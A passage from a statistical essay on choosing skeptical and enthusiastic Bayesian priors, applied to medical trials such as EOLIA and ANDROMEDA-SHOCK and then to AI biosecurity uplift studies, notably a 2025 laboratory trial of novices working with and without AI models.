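| Moderately enthusiastic | 264 patients, ratio 0.78 | 0.78 (0.63 to 0.96) | 99% | 61% | 8% |
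| Strongly enthusiastic | 100 patients, ratio 0.67 | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) | 99% | 73% | 22% |
| Previous ECMO studies | three studies at full weight | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.94) | 99% | 83% | 48% |

Under the four skeptical and enthusiastic priors, the chance that ECMO helps at all ranged from 50% to 95% before the trial and from 88% to 99% after it, so the disagreement nearly disappeared. The chance that ECMO cuts the risk of death by at least a fifth ranged from 7% to 77% before the trial and still ranged from 18% to 73% after it, so a reader who needs an effect of that size learns rather little from the trial's 249 patients.

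A more hopeful prior can make a very large effect less probable. The moderately enthusiastic prior gives a ratio below 0.67 an 8% chance, compared with 18% under the neutral prior, because the enthusiastic prior is narrow and centred on an effect smaller than that. Readers can learn little from a label such as "enthusiastic" unless they also know the prior's centre and width.

Only one of the previous studies was randomised, so Goligher and colleagues also tried cutting the weight of each patient from those studies by 75%. This lowered the chance of a ratio below 0.67 from 48% to 36%, but the chance of any benefit only fell from 99% to 98%.

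The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial compared two ways of guiding treatment for septic shock, a life-threatening failure of the circulation caused by infection. Doctors aimed either to restore normal blood flow to the skin, judged by how quickly colour returned to a pressed fingertip, or to lower the level of lactate in the blood. *Systematic assessment of fluid responsiveness during early septic shock resuscitation* reports that the trial enrolled 424 patients in five Latin American countries. After 28 days, 34.9% of the fingertip group had died, compared with 43.4% of the lactate group (p = 0.06).

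*Effects of a Resuscitation Strategy Targeting Peripheral Perfusion Status versus Serum Lactate* (Zampieri, Damiani and colleagues, 2020) applied optimistic, neutral, null and pessimistic priors. The probability that targeting peripheral perfusion reduced deaths exceeded 90% under all four priors at 28 days, and under all but the pessimistic prior at 90 days. The editorial *The Bayesian Approach: May We Learn a Lesson from the ANDROMEDA-SHOCK Trial?* (Franchi, Biuzzi and colleagues, 2020) adds that the probability of an odds ratio below 0.8 was at least 80% under every prior except the pessimistic one.

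Some of that strength came from a change of regression model. The original analysis used a Cox model, which compares death rates over time. Zampieri and colleagues also ran a conventional mixed logistic regression, which gave an odds ratio of 0.61 and a p-value of 0.022, so the result was significant without any prior. The raw deaths are less impressive. With 212 patients in each group, the published percentages correspond to 74 and 92 deaths:

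odds ratio = (74 ÷ 138) ÷ (92 ÷ 120) = 0.70

standard error of its logarithm = √(1/74 + 1/138 + 1/92 + 1/120) = 0.20

On these figures, a neutral prior gives a 96% chance of some benefit but only a 75% chance of an odds ratio below 0.8. The planners had hoped for a 15% reduction in mortality. If that means 15 percentage points, from 43.4% to 28.4%, the corresponding skeptical prior has a standard deviation of 0.40 and lowers those chances to 95% and 64%, respectively. The strategy probably helps under either prior, but the conclusion that it helps a lot depends partly on the model, and testing four priors does not reveal that dependence.

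### A trial that left the priors apart

Before the bowel cancer trial from the previous section, the skeptic gave the drug combination a 6% chance of being clinically worthwhile, and the enthusiast gave it 52%. The trial raised these chances to 35% and 74%. Both readers now agreed that the treatment had some effect, but they still disagreed about using it.

When Spiegelhalter and colleagues added evidence from an earlier, less favourable trial, the skeptic became more certain of some benefit, but the chance of a worthwhile one fell from 35% to 22%. They also calculated a 41% chance that, after another 188 deaths, the skeptic's final 99% interval would still include no difference. Someone who ignored the prior would have put the chance of such an inconclusive result at only 9%, and might have stopped the trial believing that the outcome was settled. When Spiegelhalter and colleagues wrote,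 the treatment had not gained acceptance in Europe, and trials there were continuing.

### Whether a prior can rescue a failed trial

Statisticians reanalysed EOLIA and ANDROMEDA-SHOCK after both trials had missed statistical significance, which critics find suspicious. Franchi and colleagues describe the objection that Bayesian methods serve as a "booster" for a result that fell short, and that nobody would have reanalysed ANDROMEDA-SHOCK if it had succeeded. They reply that priors pull unrealistic effects back towards plausible values.

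That reply works for skeptical priors, all of which made the EOLIA result weaker. It does not cover enthusiastic priors, which can strengthen a result, or account for a change in the standard of proof. A two-sided p-value of 0.09 in favour of a treatment corresponds to a probability of benefit of about 95.5% under a flat prior (1 − 0.09/2), so "not significant" and "96% probable" are nearly the same finding. "96% probable" sounds like a success because readers don't compare it with the usual threshold, which is 97.5% on this scale. By that standard, EOLIA falls short under the neutral prior and both skeptical ones but passes under the enthusiastic ones. An analyst who chose the prior after seeing the data could have reached either conclusion.

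Goligher and colleagues state that their analysis was unplanned and unregistered, but they kept the original hypothesis and main outcome and reported every prior in the range. They could no longer ask doctors what they had believed before EOLIA, because the results would have influenced the answers. Reporting the whole range guards against choosing one convenient prior, but it does not correct for how researchers choose trials to reexamine. If they reexamine only trials that narrowly missed statistical significance, they will find many probable benefits.

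The stronger safeguard is to fix the priors, the effect sizes of interest and the required probability before any results exist. The CHART investigators collected their priors before the trials began, and the monitoring committee saw Bayesian results at each meeting. ANDROMEDA-SHOCK had a published plan for its main analysis, *Statistical analysis plan for early goal-directed therapy using a physiological holistic view*, intended to prevent bias, but the Bayesian analysis was added later.

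Spiegelhalter quotes David Cox, who argued that "prior" refers to what one would believe without the data, and that an analyst can assess this after seeing them. Cox conceded that doing so carries considerable dangers. Logically he is right, but readers have no way to check that an analyst has set the results aside, while a dated protocol at least lets them check that the prior came first.

### What regulators and statisticians ask for

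In 1994, Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed that authors put the estimates and standard errors in the usual results section and the Bayesian analysis in a separate section on interpretation. There they would give the source of each prior, show how the conclusions change across several priors, and report the probabilities that the effect lies below, within and above the range of equivalence. Readers who reject every prior could still use the results section.

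In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released draft guidance titled *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. FDA asks companies to build the prior through a systematic, documented process, specify it in full in the trial protocol, and justify both its content and its influence on the result. If the prior draws on previous trials, FDA suggests that choosing the method before seeing those trials' results can help. The agency also warns that a trial's performance depends more on the prior when the sample is small.

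FDA describes three ways to set the criterion for a trial's success. If the prior expresses no real information, a company can choose the required posterior probability so that an ineffective drug would pass no more than 2.5% of the time. If the prior accurately summarizes earlier evidence, the company and FDA can interpret the posterior probability directly and decide whether the remaining chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough. The decision then depends far more on how well the prior is justified. The third way is to weigh benefits against risks, for example by requiring an effect large enough to outweigh the drug's risks, or by formally comparing the harm of approving an ineffective drug with the harm of rejecting an effective one.

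FDA is open to skeptical priors but cautious about them. It says they may suit a field where closely related drugs have failed, or a new drug that is unlikely to offer more than a small improvement. They can also guard against stopping a trial early for success, while enthusiastic priors can guard against stopping early for futility. FDA notes that skeptical priors have not been standard practice in drug development, but Spiegelhalter quotes a senior FDA biostatistician who in 1994 wanted to see them used more routinely.

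In the draft, FDA also says that when the main prior is informative, it is often helpful to repeat the analysis with a prior that adds little or no information, as a sensitivity analysis. Becaris Publishing reports that the agency recommends trying other plausible priors and different degrees of borrowing. This is close to a community of priors, although FDA does not require the skeptical, neutral and enthusiastic set.

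The document is not binding. The FDA announced it in the Federal Register on 12 January 2026 and took comments until 13 March, but does not appear to have issued a final version. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, was concerned that companies might find the expectations for priors and sensitivity analyses too burdensome, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. For the three priors used here, justifying an informative prior takes much longer than the calculation.

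### What carries over to uplift studies

Before recruiting anyone, a team planning an uplift study could follow the CHART investigators' example by calculating a skeptical and an enthusiastic prior from the design effect, choosing a materiality threshold, and recording all three in the protocol with the probability needed for a decision. Reanalyses of published uplift studies are post hoc, like the EOLIA reanalysis, and deserve the same caution.

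Uplift research largely lacks the stock of earlier trials that medicine has. The neutron team could draw on randomised trials of the same kind of treatment, which predicted the result better than the experts did. Even then, statisticians were wary of giving old results full weight. Uplift studies differ from one another in task, participants and AI model, so an analyst who pools them has reason to discount them more heavily than Goligher and colleagues discounted the ECMO studies. Expert forecasts can fill part of the gap, but the CHART and neutron trials are a reason not to rely on them alone.

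Clinical trials and uplift studies also measure different kinds of outcome. Death within 60 days means the same thing in every hospital, and doctors can translate a change in mortality into lives. Goligher and colleagues estimated that a reduction of 2 percentage points would save about 500 people a year in the United States, so they had a basis for treating it as a possible threshold. Their estimated probability of at least that much benefit ranged from 78% to 98%, depending on the prior. An uplift study measures success at a proxy task, and no similar calculation converts a 2-point increase in success into a number of attacks. The materiality threshold therefore rests on a judgement that the study cannot test, and changing the prior does not reduce that uncertainty.

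Clinical trials of this kind also record many more events than AI uplift studies do. EOLIA was small by the standards of heart disease research, but about 100 of its patients died, and the skeptical prior supplied about 30% of the posterior mean. In the first attempt at the Los Alamos pilot, four people finished the task, so the skeptical odds ratio prior from the previous section would supply about 83% of the posterior mean.

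## Expert forecasts and earlier studies as sources of priors

When the prior largely determines the posterior, as it would in the Los Alamos pilot, readers will want better grounds for it than a sample-size calculation. Expert forecasts and earlier trials are the obvious candidates. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices provides both. A panel of forecasters predicted its result, and the trial now counts as an earlier one because developers have replaced the AI models it tested.

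### What forecasters expected

In August 2025 the trial's organisers approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Each respondent predicted what share of the novices in each group would complete all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

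| Respondents | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI | Gap in points | Implied odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.7 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.2 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.6 |

The median biosecurity expert fell between the other two groups. In the trial, 6.6% of novices succeeded with the internet alone and 5.2% succeeded with AI. The typical respondent therefore overestimated both rates, but overestimated the rate with AI by far more.

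The odds ratios are approximate because they are calculated from the median forecasts, which can give a different result from the median of the forecasters' own odds ratios. Suppose three forecasters expect success to rise from 5% to 20%, from 10% to 12% and from 30% to 31%. The medians are 10% and 20%, which give an odds ratio of 2.25, but the forecasters' own odds ratios are 4.8, 1.2 and 1.05, with a median of 1.2. Calculating the size of this difference for the survey would require the individual responses.

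Even so, 2.7 is close to 2.93, the odds ratio at the centre of the enthusiastic prior. That prior came from the trial's planning assumptions, but it roughly matches what a typical respondent believed. The virologists' 1.6 is somewhat closer to the centre of the skeptical prior than to that of the enthusiastic prior on the log scale.

With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups are uncertain. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists' forecasts with everyone else's and found p-values of 0.065 for the AI group and 0.179 for the internet-only group. They also resampled the responses, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the resamples.

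### Separate priors for the base rate and for uplift

The virologists were furthest off on the base rate (the success rate without AI). Their median forecast of 30% puts the odds of success about six times too high. They also forecast the smallest relative uplift of any group in the table, which was the closest to the trial's odds ratio of 0.78, but that estimate is too imprecise to show that they were more accurate. Most of their 40% forecast for the AI group reflects their confidence in novices, so that figure alone would make them look like the strongest believers in AI's help.

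An analyst can keep the two beliefs apart by writing

log odds of success without AI = a

log odds of success with AI = a + b

and giving a and b separate priors. The prior for a describes how capable novices are, and the prior for b describes uplift.

Treating a survey's distributions for the two success rates as unrelated makes the prior for uplift too wide, because a person who thinks novices are capable will expect more of them to succeed in both groups. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about each log odds has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of b is √(1 + 1), or 1.41, if the two are unrelated, and √(1 + 1 − 1.8), or 0.45, if their correlation is 0.9. Ignoring that correlation would make the prior about three times too wide, because it would count uncertainty about novices' ability as uncertainty about the effect of AI. A survey can avoid the problem by asking directly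 for the ratio, or by asking for the rate with AI on the assumption that the rate without it is known.

The prior for *a* still matters when a safety team sets its threshold in percentage points, because two people with the same beliefs about *b* could disagree about whether a model crosses that threshold.

A trial can also narrow the prior on the base rate faster than the prior on uplift, settling disagreement about novices' ability while the size of uplift remains uncertain. Five of the 76 people in the internet-only group succeeded, which gives a 95% range of 2.8% to 14.5% for the base rate using the Wilson method, a standard interval for small counts. This range excludes the virologists' median forecast but not the superforecasters'. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, counts this baseline among the trial's main results because novices' ability had been a major point of disagreement.

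Some of the public debate is about a, although it often sounds like a debate about b. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. A reader who accepts this should raise the prior for a, but the argument alone gives no reason to think that AI multiplies the odds of success by a larger factor.

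### How the respondents changed their minds

The survey also asked for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks. Three months later the institute told respondents the trial's results, showed them one another's forecasts and asked again. Of the 77 original respondents, 65 replied. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged.

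The respondents' own conditional forecasts suggest that a change of a tenth of a percentage point was about the right size, even though their prediction for the AI group was five times too high. Asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7%, up from 0.3%. A fivefold uplift thus went with a 2.3-fold increase in risk. If risk follows a constant power of the success ratio, that power is ln(0.7/0.3) ÷ ln 5, or about 0.53. The panel had expected a success ratio of 27/12, or 2.25. Replacing that with no uplift should divide the risk by 2.25^0.53, or about 1.5, which lowers it from 0.3% to 0.2%. The agreement with the panel's actual update is partly luck, since medians need not obey a formula that individuals follow.

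A safety team could also use those conditional forecasts to defend one materiality threshold over another. The threshold otherwise has no link to real-world harm. The forecasts record how much risk informed people attach to a given laboratory result, although they don't measure the link itself.

Parry and colleagues report that the middle half of the outbreak forecasts covered a notably narrower range in the second survey. They suggest that the results and the shared forecasts together produced the consensus, but everybody saw both, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Shared evidence does bring forecasts closer together. If forecasters hold normal priors of equal width with different centres, new data multiply the distance between those centres by the weight given to the prior. For this trial and the standard priors, that would roughly halve their disagreement about uplift. But people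 can also move towards the group just because they learn that others disagree. The range would also narrow if the twelve people who dropped out had held extreme views. The institute could have separated the effect of the results from that of the shared forecasts by showing a random half of the panel only the results.

The 65 people in the second survey had read each other's answers, so their forecasts provide less information than those of 65 people who had not. A narrow range among them is therefore a poor guide to how narrow the prior should be. Their later forecasts also take the trial's result into account. An analyst who used these as a prior for the same trial would count its data twice, but could use them as a prior for a future trial.

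The panel's median respondent expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the study were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% by 2030. With the base rate still at 6.6%, those forecasts imply odds ratios of about 1.07 and 1.7. The panel's initial forecast was near the centre of the enthusiastic prior, but its 2026 forecast was close to the centre of the skeptical one. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one success in a group of 77 people. Chance alone would make the result vary more than that, so the range measures only how closely the respondents' best guesses agreed.

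### Which way forecasts err

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on a website where researchers collect predictions of their results. They drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare. As in the laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well. Expertise in a field did not improve accuracy, and more confident people were less accurate. Similarly, Parry and colleagues found that the virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts.

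The Social Science Prediction Platform advises researchers to combine several forecasts, shrink them towards realistic benchmarks and weight forecasters by past accuracy. One way to shrink a forecast is to treat it as a noisy observation and combine it with the skeptical prior, which is centred on zero. If the panel's log odds ratio of 1.0 is given the same precision as that prior, the result is 0.5, an odds ratio of 1.6. The equal weighting is a guess. With enough past uplift forecasts, an analyst could estimate the right amount of shrinkage, but so far there is essentially one trial to learn from.

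A survey's format can also affect the forecasts. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) randomly varied the format of a forecasting survey and found that forecasts were higher when the slider had wider bounds, but otherwise fairly robust to the format. A team that plans to build a prior from a survey should publish the questionnaire along with the answers.

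An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023) describes a study that asked PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners to forecast a field trial, and told a random selection of them that a pilot had found no effect. The forecasters were too optimistic and barely responded to the news. Self-declared experts in the area resisted it most. If uplift forecasters behave the same way, their revised forecasts after a null result will not match the posterior given by Bayes's rule, so it is safer to collect their forecasts beforehand and calculate the posterior from them.

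All of this suggests adjusting forecasts downward, but the same institute's earlier work on biological risk suggests adjusting them upward. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert had also said that reaching this level would raise the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

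Models have since moved further ahead on tests of this kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares models on a related test about human pathogens. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert biologist answering questions in their own specialty.

Forecasters underestimated how soon a model would answer hard questions well, but overestimated how much such a model would help a novice at a laboratory bench. A prior for uplift describes the second quantity, so for a trial of existing models the evidence favours shrinking the forecast effect towards zero. It would be a mistake to shrink expected progress as well, because the panel's forecast of 7% for 2026 depends on how fast models improve, which forecasters have underestimated.

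### From older models to newer ones

Unlike a drug, the AI in an uplift trial does not stay fixed. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial, lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google available in June 2025. Participants gained access to ChatGPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so even this one trial averaged over more than one generation of models.

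To use its result as a prior for a newer model, write the new effect as the old effect plus a change. If the change has an expected value m and a standard deviation τ, then

prior mean = old estimate + m

prior variance = old variance + τ²

The expected change shifts the mean, and doubt about the change widens the variance. Neither number comes from the old trial.

The best evidence on m so far is *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. They read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials for it, and the original coding counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several DNA fragments, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that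 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used a wrong method. That left only 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these consequential mistakes. A generous estimate of the effect of better advice assumes that all 60 people would have used the right fragments and method and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, 12 in 29. About 25 would then have completed the task, which is 32% of the group instead of 16%. The odds would be 2.6 times higher, a shift of 0.95 on the log scale. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly with a poor adviser may also have been better at lab work, as the reanalysis partly acknowledges. It also covers only one of the three tasks. The forecasting panel expected a smaller change, from 5.2% to 7%,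 which multiplies the odds by 1.4, a shift of 0.32 on the log scale.

Newer models do not always help people more. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, includes a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with AI assistance. They averaged 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the later Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. An analyst who assumed steady improvement would have wrongly expected fewer failures with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5.

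Researchers can also measure m directly by assigning people to different models. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to speed up a program. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight. The task was coding, so this 1.8-fold difference in time is weak evidence about pipetting, but a biology trial could use the same design.

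By early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the forecast of 7% remains untested. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence on novices in the laboratory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That conclusion fits poorly with a forecast of almost no uplift and is a reason to choose a larger m, but it can't be used to set the value of m because it is the company's overall judgement of risk and not an estimated success rate.

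In development economics, Vivalt found that someone who predicts a study's effect from a database of earlier evaluations should expect an error larger than the effect itself. By that rule of thumb, if the effect is a doubling of the odds, or 0.69 on the log scale, τ should be at least about 0.69.

An analyst who cannot specify m or τ can discount the old data instead. Counting each old participant as a quarter of a person, as Goligher and colleagues did with the earlier ECMO studies, multiplies the variance by four and does not change the mean. Discounting is simple and easy to disclose, but it keeps the prior centred on the old result even when there is good reason to expect that the effect has moved in a particular direction.

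A hypothetical repeat with 76 people per group, in which 16 succeed with AI and five without, shows how much the choice matters. The gain is about 15 percentage points, the size METR's post gives as an example of a larger uplift. The log odds ratio is 1.33 (standard error 0.54), compared with −0.25 (standard error 0.69) in the original. The table uses m = 0.6, about midway between the two estimates above, and τ = 0.69.

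| Use of the old trial | Prior mean (SD), log odds ratio | Posterior odds ratio | Chance that AI at least doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | flat | 3.8 | 88% |
| Pool it fully | −0.25 (0.69) | 2.1 | 53% |
| Shift the mean | 0.35 (0.69) | 2.6 | 73% |
| Widen the variance | −0.25 (0.98) | 2.6 | 71% |
| Shift and widen | 0.35 (0.98) | 3.0 | 81% |
| Discount to a quarter | −0.25 (1.38) | 3.1 | 80% |

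Full pooling treats the two trials as measurements of the same effect. It estimates an average effect for 2025 and 2026 models, weighted by each trial's precision, but no release decision is about that average. Whenever models are improving, the pooled estimate also understates the danger, and adding more trials of obsolete models would narrow the uncertainty interval around an estimate that is too low.

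Analysts also cannot use a significance test to decide whether to pool, because small trials have as little power to detect a change between models as they have to detect uplift. The two log odds ratios in the example differ by 1.58 with a standard error of 0.88, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.07. An analyst who pooled unless the difference was significant would pool these trials, even though the odds ratio rose from 0.78 to 3.8.

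The internet-only group is better suited to pooling because its participants never used the models that changed. If the imagined repeat also had five successes among 76 people, adding the 2025 group would reduce the standard error of the new log odds ratio from 0.54 to 0.43. Even then, pooling requires similar recruits and an internet that gives novices no more help than it did before. When METR (2026) repeated its study of software developers, it combined 10 of the original participants with 47 new ones from a more varied set of projects. Wider use of AI had made the effect harder to measure, and selection effects (distortions from who takes part and which tasks they bring) were severe enough that METR began to redesign the study.

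## The laboratory trial of novices under each prior

Nine of the 153 novices in Hong and colleagues' trial completed all three core tasks, while the success rates assumed in planning implied about 45. With so few successes, a skeptic and an enthusiast can both accept the result and still disagree about whether the AI models of mid-2025 helped at all, though the trial brings them closer to agreement on whether the help was large.

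### How the trial worked

Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, and attended 37 on average. Four in five were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models alongside the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

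The tasks were pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three make up the core sequence, which models the essential steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Staff had already equipped and stocked the laboratory, so a participant who succeeded might not have been able to set one up alone.

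The AI models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured how much help the models could give a novice, which may be more than the public versions would have given.

Two couriers collected samples under coded identities, and the assessors received them in mixed batches without knowing which group each sample came from. The analysts learned the groups only after they had fixed the analysis plan. Participants knew whether they had AI. The organisers blocked AI services on the study's devices and network to keep the internet-only group from using them. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in that group said they had used an AI tool at least once, and seven gave no answer. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions, so AI use in the internet-only group probably explains little of the result.

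The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, partly funded the trial. Funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. A developer may prefer to see little uplift, so it helps that Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the work began and the analysis plan before anyone saw results by group.

### The main result

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided p-value is 0.76, which means that if AI made no difference, four or more of the nine successes would fall in the AI group about 76% of the time.

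This reanalysis applies the standard skeptical and enthusiastic priors, on the odds ratio scale, to the counts published by Hong and colleagues, who did not analyse this outcome under either prior.

log odds ratio = ln[(4 ÷ 73) ÷ (5 ÷ 71)] = −0.251

standard error = √(1/4 + 1/73 + 1/5 + 1/71) = 0.691

The precision of the data is 1/0.691², or 2.093, and the precision of either normal prior is 2.345. The posterior means are

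skeptical: (2.093 × −0.251) ÷ 4.438 = −0.118

enthusiastic: (2.345 × 1.074 − 2.093 × 0.251) ÷ 4.438 = 0.449

and both posteriors have a standard deviation of 1/√4.438, or 0.475.

| Prior | Posterior odds ratio (95% credible interval) | Any uplift | Odds ratio above 2 | Odds ratio above 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.89 (0.35 to 2.3) | 40% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Neutral | 0.78 (0.20 to 3.0) | 36% | 9% | 3% |
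| Enthusiastic | 1.57 (0.62 to 4.0) | 83% | 30% | 9% |

The skeptic ends up thinking uplift is slightly more likely than the neutral reader does. The trial's results favour the group without AI, and the skeptic's prior, which is centred on zero, pulls the estimate back towards no difference.

Before the trial, the skeptic gave AI a 50% chance of helping at all and the enthusiast gave it 95%. Afterwards, the figures were 40% and 83%, so the gap only narrowed from 45 percentage points to 43. On whether AI at least doubled the odds of success, the gap fell from 58 points to 26. On whether the odds ratio reached 2.93, the effect the trial was designed to detect, it fell from 45 points to 9. The trial should therefore nearly settle whether these models almost tripled the odds of success, but not whether they helped at all.

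The prior contributes 53% of the posterior mean. It would have contributed about a quarter if the planners had predicted the success rates correctly. The shares differ because the information in a trial like this depends much more on the number of successes than on the number of people.

A null result has to persuade the enthusiast, whose prior roughly matches what Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected. Whether it does depends on the materiality threshold. If a safety team would act on a doubling of the odds, the enthusiast still sees a 30% chance that the models had an effect at least that large. McCaslin and colleagues' example text sets a higher threshold, a gain of 30 percentage points. From a base rate of 6.6%, that gain requires an odds ratio of 8.2, and the enthusiast would put the probability of an effect that large below one in a thousand. If the true base rate is 14.5%, the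 top of its 95% range, the required odds ratio falls to 4.7 and the probability rises to about 1%. Even an enthusiast should therefore accept that the mid-2025 models fell short of the 30-point threshold for novices like these.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. For someone who started near the enthusiastic prior, that is the right direction and probably the right size of change, because their probability of a doubling should fall from 72% to 30%.

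### How fragile nine successes are

The normal curve only roughly approximates the likelihood when a study has nine successes. A more exact likelihood, which follows the logic of Fisher's test, is the probability at each odds ratio that exactly four of the nine successes fall in the AI group. Numerical integration with that likelihood gives a 40% chance of any uplift for the skeptic, 35% for the neutral reader and 83% for the enthusiast. The chances of a doubling are 4%, 9% and 31%. The normal approximation used in the table gives values within about one percentage point of these.

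Chance matters far more, since one or two lucky participants can swing the result, as Active Site points out. If six people in the AI group had succeeded instead of four, the odds ratio would have been 1.2. The neutral reader would then have put the chance of some uplift at 61% instead of 36%, and the skeptic would have put it at 58% instead of 40%. The enthusiast's estimate would have risen less, from 83% to 91%, but the enthusiast would have put the chance of a doubling at 43% instead of 30%.

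Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the success rate they observed in the internet-only group, the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3.

### Cell culture and the other tasks

The separate tasks contain more successes, so the data have more weight relative to the prior. The counts in the table are calculated from the published success rates. Each of the last two columns gives three percentages, for the skeptical, neutral and enthusiastic priors in that order.

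| Task | With AI | Internet only | Odds ratio | Any uplift | Odds ratio above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 of 77 | 59 of 76 | 1.30 | 71%, 74%, 92% | 7%, 14%, 27% |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 1.79 | 94%, 96%, 99% | 22%, 37%, 49% |
| DNA assembly | 12 of 77 | 14 of 76 | 0.82 | 35%, 32%, 70% | 1%, 2%, 8% |
| Virus production | 14 of 77 | 9 of 76 | 1.65 | 81%, 86%, 97% | 17%, 34%, 50% |
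| RNA measurement | 8 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 1.65 | 73%, 80%, 96% | 17%, 37%, 56% |

Cell culture shows the clearest uplift. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it. The prior contributes only 21% of the posterior mean, and all three readers think uplift very probable, so a skeptic who rejected uplift in the main result should accept it here. The AI group also finished about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts.

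It is still one task of five, and it stands out partly because it had the best result. The one-sided p-value for cell culture was 0.059. If AI had no effect on any of the four secondary outcomes and they were independent, the chance that at least one would do as well as that is

1 − (1 − 0.059)⁴ = 0.22

or about one in five. Hong and colleagues chose not to correct for this, on the grounds that each task reflects a distinct skill. They also report a significant result (p = 0.025) among the 128 people who met the attendance rule. That analysis leaves out participants because of something that happened after random assignment, so the groups may no longer be comparable, and the figures for all 153 people are the safer ones.

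The odds ratio of 1.79 can also make the effect look larger than it is. Because success at cell culture was common, it corresponds to a risk ratio of only 1.25. Doubling the odds would have raised success from 55% to 71%, which would be a useful gain for a student but would hardly change who can grow cells.

The choice of prior matters more for this task than the agreement in the table suggests. The standard priors come from the success rates that the planners assumed for the whole core sequence. For cell culture alone, they assumed a rise from 53% to 58%, an odds ratio of 1.22. A skeptical prior built from that figure would have a standard deviation of 0.123 and carry 88% of the weight in the posterior mean. The chance of any uplift would then be 72% instead of 94%, and the estimated odds ratio would shrink to 1.07. Few reasonable skeptics are that certain, and the 5-point rise is not a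 proper design effect, because the planners used it as one input to a simulation and did not choose the sample size to detect it. An unrealistically small assumed effect can make a skeptical prior too strong, just as an inflated one makes it too weak.

The planners expected most of the uplift to come from DNA assembly (an assumed rise from 58.5% to 85.5%) and virus production (42% to 63%). But DNA assembly was the only task on which the AI group did worse. Rodriguez and colleagues reanalyzed the trial and traced many of those failures to wrong advice about materials and methods. They add that the mid-2025 models performed much less robustly when participants wrote poor prompts. Novices are more likely than experts to write poor prompts and less likely to notice wrong answers.

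### Why more help on single tasks did not mean more finishers

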